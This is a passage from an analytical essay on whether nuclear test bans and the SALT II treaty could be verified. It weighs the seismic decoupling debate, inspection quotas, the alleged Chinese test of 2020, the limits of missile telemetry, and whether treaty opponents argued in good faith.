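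The American delegation then brought new findings that undermined the experts' report. Data from recent American tests suggested that the smallest explosion that analysts could tell from an earthquake had about twice the yield the experts had estimated. Calculations also showed that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more. The Soviet delegation dismissed the findings as an effort to prevent agreement. American opponents of a ban, in Congress and the government, treated them as conclusive proof that nobody could verify one.

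The physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter claimed that a cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300, making 300 kilotons look like 1. In 1960 they told Congress that adding materials to the cavity could raise the factor to 2,000. Very small nuclear explosions in Nevada showed that the materials did not have this effect. The estimate for a cavity without added materials later fell from 300 to 70.

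Teller told the same hearings he had a hunch that further developments would favour concealment. Hans Bethe, another leading physicist, replied that the next developments ought to favour detection. Bethe was mostly right, since seismic networks improved greatly over the next forty years while the claimed decoupling factor fell.

James Killian, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, later called the big hole a "bizarre concept" that was "contrived as part of a campaign to oppose any test ban". Killian was hardly neutral, since his committee had told Eisenhower in 1958 that monitoring a ban was possible and that a ban would serve American security. His charge is also about Teller's motives, which do not determine whether the physics was right. The effect was real, although Teller overstated it several times over.

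Governments tested it surprisingly seldom. Sykes lists only three nuclear tests, besides a few small chemical explosions:

- In 1966 the United States set off Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton explosion, in a salt cavity in Mississippi that an earlier and much larger nuclear test had created. It gave a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, but less than 20 at high frequencies.
- In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity in Kazakhstan, left by an earlier 64-kiloton test. The cavity was too small to decouple the explosion fully. The magnitude was 4.06, and many stations recorded it, some of them far away.
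- In 1985 the United States set off Millyard, a 0.02-kiloton explosion, in soft rock in Nevada.

The high-frequency result from Sterling matters because a seismometer closer to a test picks up more of the high-frequency waves. As Russia and its neighbours shared more data in the 1990s, Sykes came to think a muffling factor of 20 was more realistic than 70 for monitoring Russia.

### Seven inspections or three

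In the early 1960s, negotiators expected inspectors to settle doubtful cases by visiting the sites. Early in 1960, Eisenhower proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, to limit the treaty to what the monitoring network could verify. The proposal implied about 20 inspections a year. The Soviet Union accepted the general approach but did not yet agree to a number of inspections. Any chance of agreement ended that May, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

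President Kennedy revived the plan in 1961, asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which would accept only three and later withdrew that offer. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three, reportedly in the mistaken belief that Washington would agree. Kennedy lowered his request to seven. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt secure enough at home to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and influential members of Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit with his colleagues by agreeing to three.

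Neither quota could have guaranteed that inspectors would find a secret test. Suppose the network recorded 100 unidentified events in a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspectors who chose at random would have a 7 per cent chance of visiting the right site under Kennedy's quota and a 3 per cent chance under Khrushchev's. Real inspectors would have had better odds because they would have gone to the most suspicious events first. Still, four extra visits a year seem unlikely to have made the difference between a safe treaty and a dangerous one.

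The National Academies' account calls the inspection quota a symbol of wider differences. The United States also wanted eight to ten unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides had not agreed on how inspections would work either. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, saying that the West would use them for espionage. Within weeks the two sides agreed on the Limited Test Ban, which left underground testing legal.

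Sykes calls the claims about decoupling a major factor in the American decision to settle for a limited ban. The National Academies' account gives much more space to the quotas and to domestic opposition on both sides, so decoupling was probably one of several obstacles.

### The claim about a 70-kiloton test

In October 1999, before the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the majority leader, Trent Lott, said that decoupling could make a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test, which the monitoring system could not detect. Senator Jesse Helms made a similar claim about a 60-kiloton test. Lott took the factor of 70 from Larry Turnbull, chief scientist of the intelligence community's arms control staff.

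The arithmetic is right if signal strength is proportional to yield, because a 70-kiloton explosion muffled by a factor of 70 would then give the signal of a 1-kiloton explosion. The conclusion that the system would miss the test is doubtful. By Sykes's figures, a 1-kiloton signal was above the network's design threshold wherever seismic waves travel well. It is also twice the CTBTO's present figure of 500 tons. But Lott did not need the full 70 kilotons to make his point. If a tester could achieve a factor of 70 at any size, an explosion of just under 35 kilotons, more than twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would give a signal below 500 tons.

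The claim therefore depends on whether anyone could build a cavity for such a test. Turnbull argued that many countries could. He said the mining and petroleum industries had made large cavities in both salt and hard rock, at a small cost compared with producing the nuclear material. He also thought a tester could keep the radioactive debris from escaping.

The size of the cavity is a serious obstacle. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that fully decoupling 5 kilotons in salt would take a cavity large enough to hold the Statue of Liberty and its pedestal. At the same depth, 70 kilotons would need fourteen times that volume. The tester would have to dig the cavity and dispose of the excavated material without anyone noticing.

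The cavity must also survive and stay sealed. Sykes examined a list of the largest known cavities in hard rock and found none suitable for fully decoupling an explosion of more than about 1.5 kilotons. William Leith, of the US Geological Survey, drew a chart from the same data that seemed to allow up to 15 kilotons, which is still less than a quarter of 70 kilotons. Sykes objected that Leith had looked mainly at volume and paid little attention to leaks.

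J. E. Carothers, who had headed the American panel that reviewed whether underground tests would leak, said in 1992 that building a cavity in hard rock to muffle a 20-kiloton explosion would be an unprecedented feat of engineering. He said the panel would probably not approve such a test, and that he would not go into the cavity even in a hard hat. In 1993 American scientists buried chemical tracers with a 1-kiloton chemical explosion in Nevada. The tracers came up along faults in the rock for months afterwards. Radioactive gases from a secret nuclear test could escape the same way and reveal it.

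Sykes concluded that leaks and unstable cavities would probably limit decoupled tests in hard rock to less than a kiloton. He thought Russia might manage a test of a few kilotons in salt but would probably be caught. He estimated that seismometers could detect decoupled explosions of 2 to 3 kilotons in Russia's thick salt deposits if decoupling reduced the seismic signal by a factor of 70, and of 0.4 to 0.7 kilotons if the factor was 20.

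The American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America reached a similar view in a joint statement of 6 October 1999, which had taken a year to prepare. They said that only countries with long testing experience could credibly hide a test, and only up to a few kilotons. They also said that no country could count on concealing a programme of tests, even at low yields, and they were confident that monitoring would meet the treaty's verification goals.

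Sykes knew of no decoupled nuclear test in hard rock or in a mined cavity in salt. A cheater would therefore be taking a large risk with an untried method, and estimates of what is possible rest on calculation and small experiments. Even so, nothing in the record comes close to supporting the claim that a 70-kiloton test could be hidden.

### Novaya Zemlya, September 1999

Shortly before the Senate vote, American newspapers reported that Russia might have carried out two small nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, on 8 and 23 September. According to the *Washington Post*, the CIA had concluded that it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance.

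Norwegian seismologists continuously calculate the smallest event that their network would probably detect at this test site. On 23 September the threshold was magnitude 1.84, and the network detected nothing. Sykes calculated that any explosion in contact with rock must have been smaller than about 1 ton, and that one in a large, deep cavity in hard rock was unlikely to have been larger than about 15 tons. Even if the cavity muffled the explosion by the full factor of 70, which nobody has achieved in hard rock, the limit would be about 70 tons.

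Sykes believed that Russia could learn no more from a test of 1 to 15 tons than from a permitted subcritical experiment. He gave no figure for 8 September, saying only that the limits were somewhat higher at other times. These numbers do not apply to the rest of the world, because Novaya Zemlya is unusually easy to monitor, with sensitive stations nearby and few earthquakes.

The CIA's conclusion and Sykes's figures are compatible. The CIA was asking whether it could confirm compliance with a zero-yield ban, which prohibits even explosions of a few tons that no agency could rule out. Sykes asked whether Russia could have hidden any useful tests.

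### What small tests are good for

A state can build a crude fission bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. Tests help it make weapons lighter, safer or more powerful. The first three rows below come from Liang's summary of a 2012 National Academies report. The last two come from the physicist Richard Garwin's 1999 Senate testimony, as quoted by Sykes. An unboosted weapon does not use fusion fuel to increase the power of its fission stage.

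| Yield of the test | What a state could use it for |
|---|---|
| Just above zero | Safety tests, some questions about design software, confirming some unboosted designs |
| Under 100 tons | Safety tests and developing low-yield, unboosted weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Improving implosion designs, confirming some untested ones, proving compact weapons |
| About 5 kilotons | Testing the kind of fission weapon a new nuclear state might want |
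| Above about 10 kilotons | Gaining confidence in a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb |

Monitoring that reliably detects explosions of a few kilotons would catch the tests in the last two rows. The treaty's supporters think those are the tests that matter. Garwin said the usefulness of smaller tests to a thermonuclear programme had been thoroughly explored and "found to be minimal".

C. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, disagreed, telling the Senate in 1999 that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept strictly to zero while others tested up to the threshold of detection. Unnamed intelligence officials told the *Washington Times* that militarily significant work was possible below that threshold.

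The National Academies' list gives Robinson's argument some support. With a threshold of 500 tons, a state could conduct some of the tests in the third row without the CTBTO's network identifying them, and decoupling would let it hide larger ones. Improving an implosion design is more than a safety check. But the list cannot show how much such improvements would change the military balance, which is what "intolerable" depends on.

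Sykes answered with the American testing record, which he took as a sign that small tests had low priority. Between 1980 and 1984, the most common yields were 7 to 20 kilotons. Only about 5 per cent of tests were below 1 kiloton, and most of those were done to study the effects of explosions. But the United States could legally test much larger devices in those years, so it had little reason to limit itself to small ones. A state that could not risk a large test might value small tests more.

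The benefit also depends on who is testing. The United States conducted 1,054 tests before it stopped in 1992, and China conducted 45 between 1964 and 1996. China would probably learn more from each additional small test than the United States would, which supports Robinson's worry about secret testing by others. Rodgers and Bermudez argue from the same imbalance that if the United States openly resumed testing and others followed, its rivals would gain the most.

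### The event of 22 June 2020

On 30 October 2025, President Trump said that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The following February, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that the president had been referring to secret tests by Russia and China. In his speech, included in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he repeated an earlier American finding that Russia had carried out supercritical tests, which involve a self-sustaining chain reaction, but he gave no date or yield for any of them.

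He was more specific about China, saying it had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with intended yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling to hide its activities and had carried out one test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, reports that no other government had confirmed the allegation as of 17 February.

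On the day of the speech, the CTBTO first replied that its network had detected no event that day consistent with a nuclear test. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, set out three possible explanations: a test might have been too weak for the network to detect, the data centre might have missed it, or there might have been no event at all.

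On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. The same day, CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart and both far below 500 tons. The organisation could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. The coordinates it gave are about 60 kilometres apart, although such weak signals allow only rough locations.

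Independent seismologists were cautious. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando, the head of seismology and verification at NORSAR, said the ratios of the different waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it might have been a natural event. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area at Lop Nor taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that the site is large and that a test might leave no visible trace.

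The 2020 signal was faint. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake-safety group, gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996. Even the weakest of these produced a signal about 140 times as strong.

Sykes's figures allow a rough estimate of the yield if the event was a nuclear test. He equated magnitude 4 with 200 to 500 tons where waves travel well. Magnitude 2.75 is 1.25 units lower, or about 18 times weaker, which gives 11 to 28 tons for an explosion in contact with rock. The National Academies' 2012 report put the decoupling factor in rock at 20 to 40, which would put the yield of a decoupled explosion at about 200 tons to 1.1 kilotons. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the salt at Lop Nor would suit decoupling, which might mean a higher factor. But Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock.

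This range fits the American allegation, which mentioned yields in the hundreds of tons. A signal too weak to identify could therefore come from a test in the third row of the table. This does not show that there was a test, because the same calculation could be done for a small earthquake. At this size, with the public evidence available, monitoring could not meet the standard that Robinson's argument requires.

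Even a confirmed nuclear explosion would leave China's purpose unclear. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might have wanted to make its warheads safer, to improve their design, or to learn what another country's hidden test would look like. The explosion might also have been an accident, as in 1957, when an American safety test unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada test site.

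The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but only once it is in force, which requires ratification by nine more states, including the United States and China. Inspectors who arrived within months might have looked for escaping radioactive gases, like the tracers that surfaced in Nevada in 1993. Years later they would have much less to find. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China visit one another's test sites without waiting for the treaty. If Washington insists on testing, they would accept an agreement that permits very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under open monitoring. This would replace the zero-yield rule with a limit closer to what the CTBTO's network can check.

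The United States is also trying to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the experiment used radioactive tracers and focused on detecting decoupled explosions. The agency will use the data to check its scientific models and refine its detection software.

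## Would undetected cheating under SALT II have mattered?

SALT II is the best case for testing the second premise, that opponents demanded a stricter standard than security required. The United States could not precisely verify every limit in the 1979 treaty, as many of its supporters admitted. They relied on Harold Brown's argument that any cheating too small to detect would gain the Soviet Union very little. This argument was strong for the number of Soviet missiles but weaker for their size. In both cases, it depended on how much a small lead in nuclear weapons mattered.

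### What the treaty limited

The main limit was on the total number of long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Each side could have 2,400 at first and 2,250 by the end of 1981, according to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Of these, at most 1,320 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft. The missile launchers in that group could number at most 1,200, with at most 820 of them on land.

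Satellites could do most of the counting, as they had for silos under SALT I. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University noted in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979) that the Soviet Union also built its missile submarines in the open at a few known yards.

SALT II counted warheads by what a side had tested, and it applied this rule to whole types of missile and launcher. Once either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted towards the lower ceilings. All the launchers in two Soviet missile areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, counted as well. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than it had already tested on that type. The limits were four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. If a missile performed the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead during a test,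 that counted as a release even if no warhead came off.

Each side could also introduce only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. To stop either side from passing off a new missile as an improved old one, the treaty limited how much an existing type could change. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of fuel, or if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile, and throw-weight is the weight of its warheads, decoys and the devices that aim and release them.

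Analysts estimated these weights partly from telemetry, the radio signals that carry performance data from a missile to its engineers during a test flight. Data on fuel flow, for example, helped them calculate launch-weight and throw-weight. The Soviet Union had begun encrypting these signals on a large scale in 1974. SALT II forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification, so each side could encrypt only the signals that the other did not need to check compliance. The two sides could dispute which signals were needed, and the United States could hardly list them without revealing what it could intercept.

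The most authoritative public assessment was the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (October 1979). The committee thought that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or high-moderate confidence, as long as Soviet practices did not change. It had high to moderate confidence in monitoring most limits on weapon characteristics, but low confidence for a few provisions that it did not name. These ratings described how uncertain the monitoring was, and the committee warned that they implied nothing about the military importance of what might be missed.

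### The listening posts in Iran

Early in 1979 the United States lost two CIA listening posts in Iran, where a revolution had overthrown the Shah. The posts had monitored the early, low-altitude stages of Soviet missile test flights. American stations in Turkey were older and farther away and could not pick up some of the same data.

In *The Battle Over Verification*, Bennett and Kupperman (1979) disagreed about how much this mattered. Charles Kupperman, of the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the treaty, wrote that the United States had virtually lost its ability to verify the power of Soviet boosters and the throw-weight of Soviet missiles. Paul Bennett, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that satellites still photographed the missiles before launch. A powerful radar in the Aleutian Islands also tracked the warheads as they came down, so analysts could calculate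 throw-weight another way.

According to The Press' *Doubt over S.A.L.T* (1979), Defense Secretary Brown said in April that the United States might have adequate facilities within a year to foil any big Soviet cheating. He also confirmed leaked CIA estimates that fully making up for the loss of the Iranian posts would take up to five years. Both estimates could be right, because Brown's one year was for catching violations large enough to matter, not for recovering everything the posts had supplied.

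Milburn and Watman defended this distinction best. They argued that military planners want to know as much as possible about a Soviet missile, but checking a treaty requires information only about the features the treaty limits, and often with less precision. For instance, a missile's accuracy matters greatly in war, but SALT II did not limit it. Daniel Christman, an army officer who supported the treaty, explained in *The Selling of SALT* that American monitoring could not measure the parts of a missile that determine accuracy, which seemed to rule out such a limit.

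The distinction does not fully explain the difference between one year and five. Brown said that much of the information from Iran concerned features that SALT II would limit. So some of what the United States would still lack after a year was relevant to the treaty, and Brown judged that the country could manage without that information.

Jake Garn, a Republican senator from Utah, rejected that judgement. In a speech that spring, published as *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations*, he said it was "a lie" that the United States had substitutes for the two sites. He said the country could not replace the sites before 1984, a year before the treaty was due to expire. The administration had considered using U-2 spy planes, but Garn, who sat on the intelligence committee, said a U-2 could not carry a large enough antenna. He said secrecy rules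 prevented him from proving his case.

Some critics treated the five-year estimate as if it applied to adequate monitoring. The strategist Edward Luttwak, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), wrote that Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, had told Congress that the treaty could not be verified reliably for another five years. But in a letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 1 August, evidently from Turner, the CIA (1979) said that American intelligence could monitor most provisions well enough to be confident that the Soviet Union could not gain "a substantial strategic advantage" by cheating. For the few remaining provisions, it expected Moscow to conclude that the risks of cheating outweighed the gains. That expectation rested on a judgement about Soviet leaders, which information from the Iranian posts could not have settled even if they had stayed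 open.

### A 5 per cent limit and a 10 per cent error

The critics' best technical argument concerned the rule on new missiles. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (Humphrey, 1980) reported that American estimates of the volume of Soviet missiles were uncertain by about 10 per cent. Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator from New Hampshire, asked how anyone could verify a 5 per cent change from a starting point known only to within 10 per cent.

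Suppose analysts estimate an old missile's launch-weight at 100 tonnes, give or take 10 per cent, so that the true figure lies between 90 and 110. They then measure its successor perfectly, at 104 tonnes. The new missile could be anything from 5.5 per cent lighter than the old one, which is just outside the limit, to 16 per cent heavier, which is far outside it.

Humphrey's argument is flawed because SALT II set no limit on volume. The volume of a cylinder depends on its length and the square of its diameter, so an error of 3 per cent in each produces an error of about 9 per cent in the volume. Analysts who knew the volume only to within 10 per cent might therefore have known the length and diameter well enough to check them. Humphrey's argument is stronger for launch-weight. If analysts estimated launch-weight from the volume and the density of the fuel, an error in the volume would produce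 the same percentage error in the weight.

How serious this was depends on the kind of error. Averaging reduces an error that varies at random from one test flight to the next. A 10 per cent error on a single flight falls to 2 per cent over 25 flights, about the number Bennett thought a Soviet missile needed before it was reliable. Averaging does not reduce a constant error, but the error may cancel out when two missiles are compared. If the instruments make every missile seem 8 per cent too heavy, they will still show correctly that one is 7 per cent heavier than another.

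The loss of the Iranian posts made this kind of comparison harder, because American analysts had used them to help measure the existing Soviet missiles and would have to measure new ones without them. Different sets of instruments may have different constant errors, which would no longer cancel when the measurements were compared. SIPRI later estimated only about 50 per cent confidence in detecting a 5 per cent change in payload, which suggests that the problem was real.

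The critics also had a precedent in SALT I, which was meant to prevent the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones. American negotiators thought limits on silo size would help prevent this, but the Soviet Union then fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged SS-11 silos. By Garn's figures, throw-weight rose from 1,500 pounds to between 7,000 and 8,000. According to Humphrey, the SS-19 first flew in a test in early 1973, but American intelligence took until early 1975 to estimate its size with enough confidence to question Moscow about it. At the time, American intelligence still had the Iranian posts, and the Soviet Union had only just begun coding signals on a large scale.

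The SS-19 shows that an imprecise limit can allow an important change, but that missile was several times more capable than its predecessor, and the United States found out about it. A hidden increase of 10 per cent would matter much less. On an SS-19 it would add 700 or 800 pounds of throw-weight, which the Soviet Union could not have used for a seventh warhead without testing the new arrangement. Radars in the Aleutians and on ships near the target area would have tracked those tests. The Soviet Union might have used the extra weight for heavier warheads or more decoys, which would be useful but hardly decisive.

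### What a cheater could have gained

Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, made the general case for the treaty in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (Scientific American, 1979). He concluded that American surveillance could detect any attempt to gain a significant military advantage by violating the agreement. Testing this claim requires estimating how much the Soviet Union could have hidden.

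Milburn and Watman examined each limit separately. They reasoned that to deploy a new kind of weapon secretly, the Soviet Union would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, its chance of missing all four would be 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6 per cent. This assumes that the stages are independent. For missiles it had already developed and tested, the Soviet Union would have to hide only production and deployment, and its chance of success would be 25 per cent.

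They accepted that small violations of this second kind might succeed, and allowed for 100 extra intercontinental missiles "to be conservative", about 4 per cent of the 2,250 launchers and bombers the treaty permitted. In the worst case, all 100 would be SS-18s, the largest Soviet missile, and would carry 1,000 warheads, but the SS-18 would also be among the hardest to hide.

The treaty's opponents were already predicting legal imbalances larger than the thousand warheads this cheating could have added. Humphrey expected the Soviet Union to have 14,500 long-range warheads by 1985 under the treaty, compared with 11,900 for the United States, a gap of 2,600. Garn pointed out that the Soviet Union could keep 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each. These 3,080 warheads alone came to nearly three for each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles. If the American missiles were in danger, it was because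 of weapons the treaty allowed, and perfect monitoring would not have helped.

We also have to compare hidden missiles with the missiles Moscow could have built openly without a treaty. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, told the Senate that the Soviet Union could have 3,000 launchers by 1985, 750 more than SALT II permitted. John Lehman, a critic of the treaty, thought the difference would be only 200 to 300 older missiles. Even his estimate is at least twice the 100 missiles Milburn and Watman thought Moscow might hide. Lehman could fairly reply that 100 modern missiles might be worth more than 300 obsolete ones, and Luttwak described the weapons Moscow would give up as primitive and decrepit.

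The intelligence committee found that the treaty would also improve America's ability to monitor the forces it limited, because without it the Soviet Union would be free to conceal whatever it liked. This seriously weakens the case for rejecting the treaty because of weak monitoring. The committee did expect Moscow to exploit every ambiguity and continue nearly all its existing concealment. But it noted that concealment under SALT I had stopped growing when the United States complained vigorously.

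Monitoring was weakest for a few systems whose range mattered more than their number or size. Milburn and Watman conceded that the range of cruise missiles could not be verified, since a missile need not fly its full range in tests. They thought this unimportant because the Soviet Union was about ten years behind in the technology and the ban on deploying long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea would lapse at the end of 1981. Kupperman was more worried, because the Soviet Union already had many submarines armed with cruise missiles and could have fitted them with longer-range ones. Milburn and Watman also thought that skilful camouflage could probably hide changes to the range of the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that the treaty did not count.

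### Whether small advantages matter

The Heritage Foundation paper quoted both sides and traced their disagreement to different assumptions about the balance of power. The administration believed that the two countries' forces were essentially equal, so small differences in particular kinds of weapons did not matter. On this view, an extra 100 missiles would be of no use to the Soviet Union, because the United States could still retaliate with its submarines and bombers.

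The opponents believed that the United States was falling behind and that even small Soviet gains sped up the decline. They did not generally expect a surprise attack. Garn said he didn't, because Soviet leaders would not want to lose 20 or 30 million of their own people, but he feared that they would use their lead to take greater risks abroad. Paul Nitze wrote that the nuclear balance was only one element of the overall balance of power, but that the Soviet Union saw it as the fulcrum on which all other levers of influence rested. He cited the crises over Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973 as evidence that the nuclear balance affected diplomacy.

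Some supporters of the treaty shared this concern. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the danger was less an attack "out of the blue" than a period when Soviet leaders felt confident enough for political adventures. He still endorsed SALT II and said the risks were acceptable, although none of the chiefs was "totally at ease" with all its provisions, according to The Michigan Daily's *Military chiefs not completely satisfied with treaty* (1979).

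Nitze's examples only partly support his argument. In 1961 and 1962 the United States had a very large lead in long-range nuclear weapons, so these crises may show that a large advantage matters, but they do not show that a government would behave differently because it had secretly added 4 per cent to its launchers. A secret advantage is also of little use for intimidation, because the other side has to know about it. It could still make the cheater bolder, which was part of what Garn and Jones feared.

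The opponents' doctrine gives a good reason for close monitoring, because if each small gain adds to a dangerous trend, someone should watch for small gains. But it also makes the large legal gains matter even more, as the opponents said. The second premise therefore holds fairly well for the number of launchers, where even someone who accepted Nitze's view had more to fear from what the treaty allowed than from undetected cheating. The case is less clear for missile size. An undetected change of a few per cent would have mattered little by itself, but the SS-19 gave the critics reason to fear that loose limits would allow something bigger.

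### Glenn, Garn and Goldwater

In July 1979 Joseph Biden, then a Democratic senator from Delaware, predicted that verification would be "the cutting issue" in the Senate (Time, *The fate of SALT II may depend on "verification"*). By the end of the month, he had decided that the treaty was verifiable. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* (Marsh, 1979) reported a growing belief among senators that adequate verification was possible. Attention was shifting to demands for higher defence spending. Sam Nunn, an influential Democrat from Georgia, wanted real increases of 4 to 5 per cent in return for supporting the treaty.

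John Glenn, a Democrat from Ohio, was considered the key senator on verification. He had read the intelligence committee's secret study without reaching a conclusion, and said that he would support the treaty if the questions about verification could be resolved. He was thinking of attaching three reservations:

- Both countries would announce every missile test in advance, including those within their own territory.
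- They would agree voluntarily not to code their telemetry. If Moscow refused, the United States might code whatever the Soviet Union coded.
- Senate committees would be notified when either side complained to the joint US–Soviet commission on compliance.

None of these conditions was impossible to meet. Two required Soviet cooperation, and the Soviets had said they would accept no changes to the treaty, but the third was within the United States' control. Glenn's standard was strict in places but far from a demand for certainty.

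Garn's was much closer. He wanted on-site inspection, so that Americans could "kick the tires", and acknowledged they would not get it. He also said that the United States had no idea how successful Soviet concealment had been "because we won't find the good ones", which is Katz's tautology again. But he also said that the United States would be unable to verify the treaty until it replaced the Iranian posts, a claim that evidence could settle, and he promised to help the administration replace them. His other objections included the SS-18s and the Backfire.

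Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican and vice chairman of the intelligence committee, doubted in March that the United States could verify the treaty. In July he said he had changed his mind after reviewing the committee's 14-volume study, partly because of his own knowledge of electronics. The Washington Post's *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* (1979) also reports that he no longer saw verification as a major problem. Marsh reported that Goldwater still intended to vote against the treaty.

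Goldwater is the clearest example of a senator whose opposition to SALT II did not depend on verification. He publicly dropped the verification argument when the evidence satisfied him, so he is a poor example of someone using it as a pretext. His change of mind is also evidence against the idea that only people who already favored the treaty thought it was verifiable.

### Afghanistan

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside, and the full Senate never voted on it. The treaty is therefore not an example of one defeated by verification demands. By October the administration was claiming, in a statement held by the American Presidency Project, that the issue of verification had been "satisfactorily resolved". This was a partisan judgement, but Marsh's reporting suggests the issue had lost some of its force.

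The debate over verification may still have contributed by taking up time. In early July Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the treaty would fail if the Senate voted then, and thought the vote might come in November. If doubts about monitoring had not taken up so much of the summer, the Senate might have voted before the invasion. But senators were also arguing about defence spending, the Backfire bomber and the fairness of the limits, and might have rejected the treaty over those issues in an earlier vote.

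The Carter administration said it would observe the unratified treaty anyway, which Humphrey called irresponsible. The United States did so until 1986, by which time the treaty would have expired even if the Senate had approved it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, President Reagan then abandoned the limits, citing excess Soviet launchers, coded test signals and the SS-25, which the United States called a second new type of missile. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was an improved version of an older missile. American monitoring had found the SS-25, but the two governments could not agree on whether it differed from the older one by more than 5 per cent, nearly the same problem Humphrey had raised in 1980.

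## Would the opponents have accepted a treaty that could be verified?

The third premise of the case against treaty opponents is that they would oppose a treaty even if monitoring met their standard. Barry Goldwater, for example, still planned to vote against SALT II after he stopped doubting that the United States could verify it. Few politicians separate their reasons so clearly, so testing the premise usually means looking at what opponents did when monitoring improved or a different treaty came along.

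### Four tests of motive

Four questions help to tell a sincere demand for verification from a pretext:

- Does support follow when the other side meets the demand? Someone who rejects a treaty only because it lacks inspectors should accept it once it has them.
- Does the demand grow once the other side meets it? If every concession brings a new requirement, the requirements may not be the real obstacle.
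- Does the same person accept weaker checks in a treaty he likes?
- Does he compare the treaty's risks with those of having no treaty? A rival that could hide 100 missiles under a treaty might openly build 500 without one.

None of these tests is conclusive. A senator may change his vote because the Cold War is ending, not because of the new inspections. Opponents may demand stricter verification because the other side has just cheated on something else. Treaties also limit different things, some of which are easier to monitor than others. Someone who never considers the alternative may be careless, or may believe that treaties lull democracies into neglecting their defences. The best evidence is private records that show what officials wanted.

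### Multiple warheads in SALT I

In 1969 the United States was testing missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT I, had a plan called "Stop Where We Are" that would have frozen the number of missiles on both sides and banned multiple warheads and missile defences. President Nixon forbade him to propose it. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), which cites a telephone call that October between Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, Nixon regarded multiple warheads as the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

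Congress wanted a ban on multiple warheads, and in April 1970 the administration proposed one. It would have prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspection. Moscow countered with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger added the inspections to make sure Moscow would refuse, which would make this a case of onus-shifting. He infers this from what the two men wanted and the terms they chose. In June, John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon that critics could fairly call the American proposal unreasonable.

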